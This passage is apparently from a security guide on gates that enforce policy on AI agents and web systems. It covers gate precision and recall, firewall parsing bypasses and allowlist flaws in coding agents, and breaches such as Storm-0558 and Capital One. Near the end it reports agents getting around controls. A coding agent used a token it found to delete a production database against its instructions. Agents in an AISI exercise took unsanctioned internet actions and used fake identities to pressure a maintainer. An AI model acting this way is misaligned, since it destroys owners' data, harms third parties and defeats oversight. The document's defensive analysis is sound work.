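A violation rate describes the agent and the gate together. To judge the gate alone, one can ask how many of its refusals were correct, and how many of the forbidden attempts it refused:

precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

recall = correct refusals ÷ all forbidden attempts

False refusals lower precision, and false admissions lower recall. If the refund gate refuses 50 calls and 45 of them were forbidden, its precision is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. If the agent made 60 forbidden attempts in all, the gate's recall is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%.

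Reddy and colleagues measured the precision of gates they had written by hand for the τ²-bench airline. Four gates together raised gpt-4o-mini's task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test.

Precision varied widely between gates, even between two deterministic gates that the same people wrote from the same policy. One checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, given its fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown. All 161 of its refusals were correct. The other checked changes to baggage, and only 2 of its 42 refusals were correct, a precision of about 5%.

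Reddy and colleagues audited five gates, including one that they left out of the final four. Together the five made 320 refusals, of which 257 were correct, for a precision of 80%. Someone who saw only that overall figure might accept the errors as necessary for safety and miss that more than half of them came from a single gate that could be fixed or removed.

Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution for the task also avoided the call, and as false if the solution included it. This method is quick and consistent, but a reference solution shows only one acceptable way to finish a task. The policy might permit a call that the solution doesn't use, and refusing that call would still count as correct, so the method can overstate a gate's precision.

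A gate whose refusals are almost always correct may still not help the agent finish its task. Reddy and colleagues removed the five gates one at a time, and task success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. It rose slightly when they removed the gate against changing the number of passengers, even though all nine of that gate's refusals had been correct. These differences are small and may be noise. But a refusal only prevents a wrong action, and the agent still has to find a right one. In one task, the agent kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

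### Why recall is harder to measure

The gate logs every refusal, so a person can estimate its precision (the share of refusals that were correct) by reviewing a sample. Calls that the gate wrongly allowed are harder to find because they look like ordinary successful calls. Someone has to search everything the gate allowed, using a separate method to decide what the policy forbids. That method is usually a second translation of the same policy, with its own errors.

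Yu and colleagues' comparison of their two rule sets gives both figures. They replayed the calls of the ungated agents through the compiled rules and the hand-written ones:

| | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the compiled rules | 228 | 159 |
| Refused by the hand-written rules | 234 | 190 |
| Refused by both | 228 | 153 |
| Precision of the compiled rules | 100% | 96.2% |
| Recall of the compiled rules | 97.4% | 80.5% |

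These numbers measure agreement with the hand-written rules, which are themselves imperfect. The compiled rules for the airline scored 100% precision even though they wrongly refuse basic economy upgrades, because the hand-written rules make the same mistake. Similarly, recall doesn't fall when both sets miss the same clause. The compiler drew rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the twelve in the retailer's.

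A language model also wrote rules for AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules on agents while they run. According to Yu and colleagues, the rules for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were usually right when they applied but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught. The settings are too different to rank these results against those of NOMOS, but recall was lower than precision in both, which suggests that a model's translation is more likely to leave something out than to forbid too much. With NOMOS, part of the reason may be that its checks and replay are designed to remove rules that block too much.

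FORGE, first circulated as PCAS, also uses a language model to translate policies. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee, since the model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the text doesn't support. They recommend checking that every relevant requirement has a rule, to find omissions that lower recall, and that a requirement justifies every rule, to find unsupported rules that can lower precision. Yu and colleagues note that the work on FORGE does not report how often such defects occur.

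On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average task success across three frontier models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The size of such gains depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Yu and colleagues cite a rise from 58% to 98% for FORGE on six selected tasks, and Reddy and colleagues found that their own gain grew from 12 percentage points to 30 on eight tasks with many of the violations that their gates target.

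Task success is also a poor substitute for recall, because a run can break the policy and still score well on a benchmark. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs without FORGE in which the agent opened product information before authenticating the customer. Thirteen of those runs received full marks.

### Correct code and incomplete rules

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their system uses rules in a formal logic language to decide which tools an agent may have and which calls it may make.

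Their experiments show the effect of missing rules. A deterministic program with a full set of rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, though this is limited evidence of its accuracy because they had designed the scenarios together with the rules. They then removed the rules about dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something over the network. Given the same facts as before, the program still classified all 12 single actions correctly, but it allowed four multi-step workflows that it should have blocked.

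A rule that is too broad can give the wrong result even when the facts it uses are correct. When Ravindran and Deochake added an analysis of each tool's source code to the evidence, their logic rules rejected two of eight harmless tools that they had previously admitted with restrictions. One was a program for controlling a computer's terminal. The analysis correctly found that it could run commands and capture the screen, and the rules treated those abilities as reasons to reject it.

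A rule can also be right but apply in too few places. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support, whose policy required verified authorisation before anyone read or changed the data of a customer in a sensitive risk category. The agent had a deterministic gate for this, which was tested and correct. But the gate had been written for deposit accounts, and the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called it.

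Testing the gate on deposit accounts could not have exposed the gap. Microsoft found it with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from the general requirement, varying the service, the kind of request and how much pressure the customer applies. The tests also record which tools the agent calls and in what order, so a developer can see whether authorisation came before data access.

The repair used Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's framework for placing controls around an agent. A single rule now checks the risk category in any record a service returns, so it does not need a list of services. On the same 72 test prompts, violations fell from 8% to 0%, while a stricter system prompt reduced them only to 6%. The agent and test cases were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about real banks, but any company that adds services over time could easily make the same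 mistake.

This repair was possible because every service labelled its records with a risk category. Microsoft also tested the agent with customers who falsely claimed authority to pressure it. No field in the data distinguished their requests from legitimate ones, so Microsoft used a classifier, a model that judges the text of the request, instead of a fixed rule. The classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations in the test. But with the stricter prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate cases. With the classifier, it mishandled 27%, the same share as with neither measure.

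Even the rule for risk categories works only if the record has a label. Microsoft's published version is a prohibition that treats a record with no risk category as "standard". If the bank adds another service and its developers forget the label, the rule will let the agent read a sensitive customer's data without authorisation. A precondition that allowed access only when the record showed an ordinary risk category would block the read, and the developers would soon find out that the label was missing.

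## Gates that misread the request or the facts behind it

A gate with the right rules can still allow the wrong action if it interprets a request differently from the program that carries it out. The gate may then approve one action while the program performs another.

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes the amount as a bare number, which the gate treats as dollars and the payment system treats as cents. To refund the $85 kettle, the agent correctly sends 8500. The gate treats this as $8,500 and blocks the refund because no manager has approved it. The shop would discover the mistake within hours, because every refund of more than $2 would need a manager's approval.

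The mistake costs money when the units are reversed. If the gate counts in cents and the payment system in dollars, the gate treats a call for 5000 as a $50 refund and allows it, and the payment system sends $5,000. The rules match the intent, and each program would pass its own tests. Only a test that follows a refund through both would expose the error.

### Firewalls and the applications behind them

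Web requests leave more room for such differences than a single number does. A request's body can be in any of several formats, each with optional and obsolete features. A web application firewall parses the body to find the fields its rules apply to, and then the application's framework, the library that handles its web traffic, parses it again.

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for differences between the two parsers. They tested firewalls from Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, along with the open-source ModSecurity, placing each in front of small applications built with popular frameworks such as Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot. Every test request contained a simple attack that the firewalls' standard rules normally block. A program altered only the rest of the request and sent 373,670 variants.

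An altered request counted as a success only if the firewall let it through and the framework recovered the attack intact. Firewalls also pass many malformed requests that no application can read. Counting those would have made more than half of the altered requests look like successes.

After discarding alterations that made no difference, the researchers had 1,207 distinct discrepancies, each between one firewall and one framework. They grouped them by the part of the request that the alteration affected, such as the declared format, the separators between fields or the field names.

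| Format | Discrepancies | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Multipart forms, often used for file uploads | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |
| Total | 1,207 | 24 |

The number of classes is the better measure of the problem, because one weakness in a firewall can recur with every framework behind it. Every framework and four of the five firewalls had at least one discrepancy. Amazon's firewall had none, although the paper's abstract lists it among the bypassed products. It ran the same version of the Core Rule Set as Microsoft's firewall and ModSecurity, so the difference probably lies in how it parses requests. The tests date from 2024, and the affected vendors have since acknowledged the reports, so the counts are weak evidence about today's products.

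An application's owner may not know which formats it accepts. Akhavani and colleagues tried the password-reset forms of several dozen popular websites. Most used the same simple format, and more than 90% of those they tested also accepted a multipart version of the form. A firewall in front of such a site has to read both formats correctly.

As a remedy, the researchers built a normaliser, a program that handles each request before the firewall does. It parses multipart bodies strictly by the published standard and rejects any that break it or rely on obsolete features. It rewrites each remaining request in a plain form with only the necessary parts, and both the firewall and the application read that version. In a test on 63 requests that had got past a firewall, drawn from all 12 multipart classes, the normaliser rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, all of which Cloudflare's firewall then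 blocked.

The result supports the principle, but the normaliser covers only multipart forms, and 856 of the 1,207 discrepancies were in the other two formats. Its rate of false refusals is also uncertain. It accepted a set of valid examples from three software projects, but nobody tested it on live traffic, where some customers may depend on old programs that send irregular requests.

The refund gate can use the same principle. It should convert the amount into a currency and a whole number of cents, reject anything it cannot convert, and pass the converted value to the payment system instead of the agent's original text.

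A gate may also read only part of a request. Cloudflare (2025) disclosed that its firewall had been holding up to 128 KB of a request's body in memory for analysis, while applications built with Next.js, a popular framework, accept 1 MB by default. Cloudflare was raising its limit to 1 MB to protect customers from a serious flaw in the related React software. Under the old limit, the firewall would have analyzed only about an eighth of a 1 MB body before deciding whether to allow the request.

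A gate can instead stop when an input is too long to parse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not parse commands longer than 10,000 characters in its analysis, so it asks the user to approve them.

### The trade-off in pattern rules

Even a firewall that parses a request perfectly has to decide whether the text is an attack. The Core Rule Set does this with regular expressions, patterns that match particular sequences of characters. According to *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), each rule belongs to one of four "paranoia levels". Level 1, the default, uses the fewest rules, and each higher level adds more until level 4 uses all of them.

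The OWASP CRS manual, *False Positives and Tuning*, gives an example of a false positive caused by the added rules. WordPress, which is blogging software, lets authors use some HTML and has its own well-studied list of safe tags. At level 2, a post with an ordinary HTML heading matches a rule against malicious markup, and the firewall may block it. The post does contain the pattern, but the rule can't take into account what WordPress will do with it.

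Harmless traffic can contain patterns that firewall rules typically react to. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) searched 64,068 ordinary browsing requests for ten such patterns and found 503 matches, or about 0.8%, mostly from normal page behaviour such as advertising trackers.

Level 1 avoids many of these false refusals but misses attacks. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set at level 1 by running a commercial scanner against a test application behind it. The firewall missed 109 of the scanner's 901 inputs for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form field, for a recall of 87.9%. One scanner and one application can't establish a general rate, and the paper was promoting its own detector, but missing about one in eight inputs is a lot for such a well-known attack.

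Moving to a higher level can reduce detection if the share of harmless requests flagged is held constant. Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted public attack texts into real browsing requests and set each level's score threshold so that the rules flagged 5% of harmless requests. Level 1 flagged between 81% and 100% of the attacks in each of seven families, and the higher levels mostly flagged fewer. This is probably because the extra rules also raise the scores of harmless requests, so keeping to the 5% limit requires a higher threshold, which some attacks no longer reach.

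A 5% limit is also far too loose for blocking. Suppose a site receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its firewall catches 90% of them:

attacks flagged = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

harmless requests flagged = 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues intended the limit for a system that sends flagged requests to a slower, more careful model. They also tested a limit of 0.1%. At that limit, a 2021 release of the rule set flagged only 11% of attacks exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public after that release. The 2026 release flagged a much larger share of them.

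The maintainers face the same trade-off whenever they try to close a gap. OWASP CRS's *False negatives false positives* (2025) describes attacks that got past the rules. Extending four rules to another part of the request, at level 2, caught 82% of these attacks but also flagged legitimate traffic.

Owners can reduce false refusals by exempting one field from one rule, which loses much less protection than switching the rule off everywhere. The manual warns that permitting a new request format is riskier, because the firewall's check may become useless for those requests if the owner doesn't also activate the right parser.

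The refund gate has an easier task than a pattern rule, which has to predict what text will do in an application the rule was not written for. Once the gate has read the refund amount correctly, comparing it with $200 gives a definite answer.

### Facts that change, and facts the agent supplies

A gate can interpret a request correctly and still make the wrong decision because a fact changes between the check and the action. Suppose two emails about the same order reach two copies of the shop's agent at once, and each copy requests a $150 refund. The gate checks the first call, finds no earlier refunds and allows it. Before the database records that refund, the gate checks the second call, again finds none and allows that too. The shop refunds $300 on an order with a $200 limit, even though the database was accurate at both checks.

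Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Looking up the history more often would shorten the gap but not close it. The usual fix is to check the refund history and add the new entry in a single database step, so that the second check cannot begin until the first refund is recorded. If the payment later fails, the shop removes the entry.

The gap can also occur within one command. If the first part changes the current folder, a file name in a later part may refer to a different file than it did when the gate checked the command. Claude Code therefore asks the user when it cannot determine which folder a later part will write to.

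Other facts are false from the start because they come from the agent. Suppose the refund tool had a field called "manager approved", and the gate's second rule relied on it instead of the approvals table. The agent might well enter "yes" because it had read that in the email about the coffee machine. The gate would then accept the attacker's claim through the agent. NOMOS, the policy compiler, avoids this by never treating the agent's claims as facts.

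The agent still has to supply some values, such as the amount of the refund. This is safe when the value describes the action itself, because the gate limits the same amount that the payment system will pay. It is dangerous when the value is evidence that the action is allowed. The order quantity in AWS's bulk-discount rule could play either role. If the tool places an order for that quantity, an agent that overstates it has to buy more goods. If the tool only applies a discount, the agent can qualify for it by overstating the quantity.

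### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Many gates identify the user from a token, a digitally signed statement that a login service issues. A valid signature proves only that someone holding the matching secret key signed the token. The gate must also check that the key may be used to sign tokens for that account, which Microsoft's email service failed to do in 2023.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, links the group to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

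The hackers had a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so they could forge valid tokens. The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, because Microsoft used separate keys for company and government accounts. But Microsoft had combined both kinds of key in one list at customers' request. It did not adequately update the code libraries that programs used to check tokens, so the libraries did not distinguish between the two kinds. When a forged token arrived for a government mailbox, the email service found the consumer key on the list, confirmed the signature and opened the mailbox.

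The theft of the key was a separate failure. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but still could not explain how the group got the key when the Board reported in March 2024. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after an outage linked to its manual process for doing so. A complete check would have limited the stolen key to consumer accounts, but the incomplete one let the group use it to access essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

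Every forged token passed the email service's test, so the service's own decisions gave no sign of the intrusion. The State Department had paid for a premium log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. One of these, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off in mid-June and alerted the department to the intrusion. Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, about six weeks after the first known access.

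The refund gate would have the same flaw if it accepted a manager's approval signed with any of the shop's keys. Someone with the key for signing the warehouse's delivery notes could then approve refunds.

### Matching the text of a command

Requests from coding agents are among the hardest for a gate to interpret. These agents often work through a shell, a program that takes a line of text and runs the programs it names. A single tool call can therefore contain a small program whose effect depends on the shell's grammar, the current folder and the machine's settings. Many coding tools let the user list which commands may run without approval, and they compare the text of each command with that list.

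The makers of these tools warn against relying on the comparison. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a page in its code editor's manual, calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor's *Agent Security* says that its allowlist is no guarantee and can be bypassed. Anthropic's manual explains that a rule matches the command as the agent usually writes it, but the same program can also be started in other ways.

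The tool and the shell can also interpret a command differently, as a firewall and a framework can with a web request. Microsoft's editor uses bash grammar to parse commands for two other shells, and its manual says this can miss differences in syntax. Claude Code has had three published flaws of this general kind within six months: GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026). In each, a parsing error let a command run without the user's approval, though an attacker first had to get malicious text in front of the agent. Anthropic has fixed all three, but the recurrence suggests that the method is fragile.

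A gate can read a command correctly and still misjudge its effect, because the same command can behave differently on a machine with different settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) records a flaw in Cursor before version 2.3 that let an agent run certain shell built-in commands that were not on the allowlist. Those commands could change settings that affect what approved programs do.

Rules that block certain command text still help prevent accidents, and UT Austin's teaching slides *Agent permissions* describe them as guardrails for that purpose. But like any denylist, these rules miss whatever their author did not foresee.

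A gate can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking typed arguments, which are separate fields with defined meanings. To limit which websites an agent can visit, Anthropic advises blocking the shell's network programs and giving the agent a dedicated tool for fetching pages. The gate can then check the site's domain against a list instead of searching for an address in a shell command. Even with typed fields, some of Claude Code's rules can miss a second name for the same thing because they check the exact value the agent sends, and they never match a field that the agent leaves out.

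The operating system can check commands later, when a running program tries to open a file or connect to the network. Coding tools use these checks in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before a command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the command and every program it starts. How the command is written no longer matters, because the system that checks the file access also performs it. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a sandboxed command can by default change files in the user's project but cannot write outside approved folders or contact arbitrary websites.

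Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218* describes a sandbox flaw in Cursor for Mac before version 3.0.0. On machines with certain other developer software installed, an agent could escape the sandbox, change the user's personal files and run commands with the user's full privileges.

The limits may also be looser than a user expects. Cursor's default setting lets the agent read files outside the project without asking, though the user can change this. Operating-system limits also apply only to files and connections. They could stop the shop's agent from contacting an unknown server, but they can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one, because both go to the same payment system over the same kind of connection. Limiting the amount still requires a gate that interprets it the same way the payment system does.

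## Actions that never pass through the gate

A gate can't stop an action it never receives, even if its rules are right and it reads every request correctly. Suppose a developer gave the shop's support agent a second tool, which issues store credit, so that the agent could apologise for late deliveries with a few dollars. No gate checks the use of this tool. When the email about the $350 coffee machine arrives again, the gate refuses the refund as before. The agent, still trying to satisfy the customer, issues $350 of store credit instead. The shop loses the money even though the gate's log shows a correct refusal.

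Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out actions that bypass the gate, but compliance is hard to verify because the evidence of a failure lies outside the gate. For example, even exhaustive testing of the refund gate would not reveal the store-credit tool.

An agent can bypass the gate through a second interface to the same resource, through a program that has more authority than its callers and uses it on their behalf, or with a credential, such as a password or access token, that works without the gate. An agent can also combine permitted calls into a forbidden result, but each of those calls still reaches the gate.

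### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave a name to the program with too much authority. It tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The Fortran compiler there was in a system folder called SYSX. The operators gave it a licence to write files in that folder so that it could record statistics about how people used the language. The company's billing records were also in SYSX.

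Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because the compiler had a licence for the folder, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked the compiler's authority to change the billing records, but the file name had come from a user who had no such authority. A confused deputy is a program that acts with authority from two sources, its own and its caller's, and cannot keep them separate. An attacker can misuse such a program without breaking into it, by giving it the name of a file that the program is allowed to change and the attacker is not.

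The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, so someone would have to keep a list of them and update it whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

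Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and permissions for things other than files needed separate mechanisms. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

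Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, so he had an interest in the claim that capability-based systems are usually smaller than those based on access lists. His diagnosis holds even if that claim is false.

### Capital One, 2019

On July 17, 2019, someone emailed Capital One to say that some of the bank's data was publicly available on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that this was how the bank learned of the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) dates the unauthorised access from about March 12, four months earlier. The intruder, whom prosecutors identified as a former Amazon engineer, got in through a firewall meant to protect the bank's web applications.

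The bank kept the data in AWS's cloud storage. A server in AWS can reach other resources without a stored password by requesting temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that outsiders cannot normally reach. The credentials are for the server's role, the set of permissions the owner has assigned to it.

A source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security that the firewall was ModSecurity, the open-source product that Akhavani and colleagues later tested, and that the bank had misconfigured it. The intruder could make it relay a request to the metadata service, a technique called server-side request forgery. The reply contained the firewall's own credentials. According to the FBI's statement in the criminal complaint, quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*, a single command obtained them, for an account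 whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall).

That role could list and read the files in the bank's storage, although a firewall that inspects web traffic has no obvious need to read credit-card applications. The storage service ran its own check on each request, found valid credentials and a role with permission, and released the files. As with the Fortran compiler, the check covered the deputy's authority, but an outsider decided how it was used.

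Several other controls could have stopped the theft or shortened it:

| Stage | What happened | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the cloud, around 2015 | The bank migrated without an effective way to assess the risks | Risk assessment |
| Entry | The firewall relayed an outsider's request to an internal address | Firewall configuration and network controls |
| Credentials | The metadata service answered the relayed request | No check on where the request began |
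| Reading | The firewall's role could list and read stored files | Limits on the role's permissions |
| Copying | The data left the bank's systems | Data-loss prevention |
| Discovery | An outsider noticed after four months | Handling of alerts |
| Oversight | Internal audit missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to act effectively on some that audit had raised | Audit and the board |

The findings on risk assessment, network controls, data loss, alerts and oversight come from the *Consent Order* (2020) of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Capital One neither admitted nor denied them. The order describes weaknesses in the bank's cloud systems generally and does not tie each one to a step in the theft, so those links in the table are inferences.

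Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, argued that AWS could require extra identifying information in every request to its metadata service, as Google's cloud already did, though the change might break older programs. Amazon blamed the firewall's configuration, not the underlying infrastructure. Johnson's point still matters because other customers had made the same mistake. The Justice Department's *Indictment* describes a scheme to exploit customers with misconfigured firewalls, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) counted more than 30 victims besides Capital One. A check in the metadata service could have protected many of them at once.

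The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News (2020). The stolen data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million, or roughly 75 cents per person affected, because it had not established effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies in time. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), called the fine the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach. The bank also reported spending more than $100 million on the clean-up.

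### Checks that some requests skip

A gate can also sit on the right path and still let some requests go around it. Next.js, the web framework from the previous section, lets developers write middleware, code that runs before the application handles a request. Some developers use it to check whether a user has logged in. In March 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-29927 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, warned that an outsider could bypass any authorisation check in the middleware. The flaw's severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

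The cause was a label that Next.js attached to its own internal requests. *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), by Vercel, the company that makes Next.js, explains that the label marked requests for which the middleware had already run, to prevent an endless loop. But the application also accepted the label on requests from outside. This is the same weakness as a "manager approved" field that the agent fills in, except that here a false label bypassed the whole check.

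Applications hosted on Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers were safe from the flaw because those services route requests in a separate system. Vercel describes its customers' protection as incidental. An owner who moved an application from Vercel to a private server could therefore have lost the check without changing any code. Vercel fixed the flaw and advises against relying on middleware alone to protect a page.

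Old interfaces are another common route around a check. Organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage their staff's accounts and permissions, and each organisation has its own separate section, called a tenant. In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) reported that a legacy interface to Entra ID did not properly check which tenant a request came from. Someone with a test tenant could combine this flaw with an undocumented kind of token, which Microsoft's own services used among themselves, to act as an administrator in almost any other tenant.

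Many customers use a feature called Conditional Access to set rules for who may sign in and under what conditions, but those rules did not apply to these tokens. Reading data through the old interface also left no record, although its replacement logs reads. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. In its advisory, Microsoft said that customers needed to do nothing, which SecurityWeek (2025) criticised for making the flaw sound less serious than it was. The advisory was accurate, but customers could not have protected themselves before the fix either.

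An email can bypass a check because of the folder it is in. Organisations that use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, can set a data-loss policy that excludes emails and documents with a chosen label. According to Microsoft's manual, Copilot may still cite these items but does not use their content. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising confidential emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected, and by February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

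Microsoft said that its access controls had "remained intact" and that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see, according to Turner in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. But the policy was meant to limit what the assistant could process, regardless of what its user could read. Microsoft did not explain in its notice whether Copilot skipped the label check for those two folders or ran it and ignored the result. In either case, an administrator who tested the policy only on an inbox would have concluded that it worked.

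### Agents that find another route

Attackers and researchers usually find routes around the gate by looking for them, but an agent may use one merely because it is trying to finish a task. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database this way on April 24, 2026, as its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

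A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything else too. With one request, the agent took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it.

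The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands. After the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but whatever the reason, the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. The agent used the API, so the safeguard Railway had built into the dashboard for people did not apply.

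Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, the better authority on what Railway offered, replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. However, those limits mostly concern where a token works, and Crane needed a token that could only change domains. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's data.

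Crane published the post before knowing whether Railway could restore the volume. At the time, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records. Crane confirmed on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway also changed the API, which now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found agents using an open route in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

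In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Nothing checked what the agents did with the connection. The activity had been going on for up to three days when general security monitoring noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

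Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI says the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

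### Enforcement at the resource

Railway's repair is the most reliable kind because the delay is now part of the deletion itself. It applies to the dashboard, the API and any interface that Railway adds later, as long as they all use the same deletion code. The shop could likewise enforce its $200 limit in the ledger that records everything it gives back on an order, rather than only in front of the refund tool. Store credit would then count towards the same total as refunds, so the agent could not get around the limit by issuing credit instead.

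A resource usually has less information than a gate placed next to the agent. The ledger receives an order number and an amount, but not the email that led to the call, so rules about provenance still need a gate that has access to the conversation. Protection at the resource also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A 48-hour delay can save a deleted database, but it would not have helped Capital One, because copying data can't be undone.

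The Capital One breach also shows that a check at the resource doesn't protect data when the permissions it enforces are too broad. The storage service checked every request and released the data because the firewall's role permitted it.

### Narrow credentials

A credential should allow only what its holder's task requires. If the firewall's role had been unable to read stored files, the intruder's stolen credentials would have given access to nothing valuable. If the PocketOS token had worked only for domains, the agent's request would have failed. In both cases the excess permission had no use, so removing it would have required only the work of finding it.

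Many owners don't do that work, partly because narrow credentials often cause errors that broad ones don't. Abdelwahab says the easiest way to create a token through Railway's own steps produced one with more access than the job needed. The vendor is best placed to fix this, by making narrow tokens the default.

But some programs need broad authority. The support agent must be able to refund any customer's order, so it is a deputy in Hardy's sense, acting on a customer's words with the shop's authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, argues that AI agents will greatly increase the number of confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

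In the shop, ordinary code could match each email to a customer account and give the agent references to that customer's orders only. An injected instruction to refund somebody else's order would then fail, because the agent would have no reference to that order. In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the agent's request contained the name of a volume and, separately, a token that worked for every volume in the account, so a wrong guess about the name was enough to destroy the production data.

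This design depends on matching the email to the right account, and a sender's address is easy to forge. It also doesn't limit what the agent does with the customer's own order, so the $350 store credit would still go through.

### Default-deny network access

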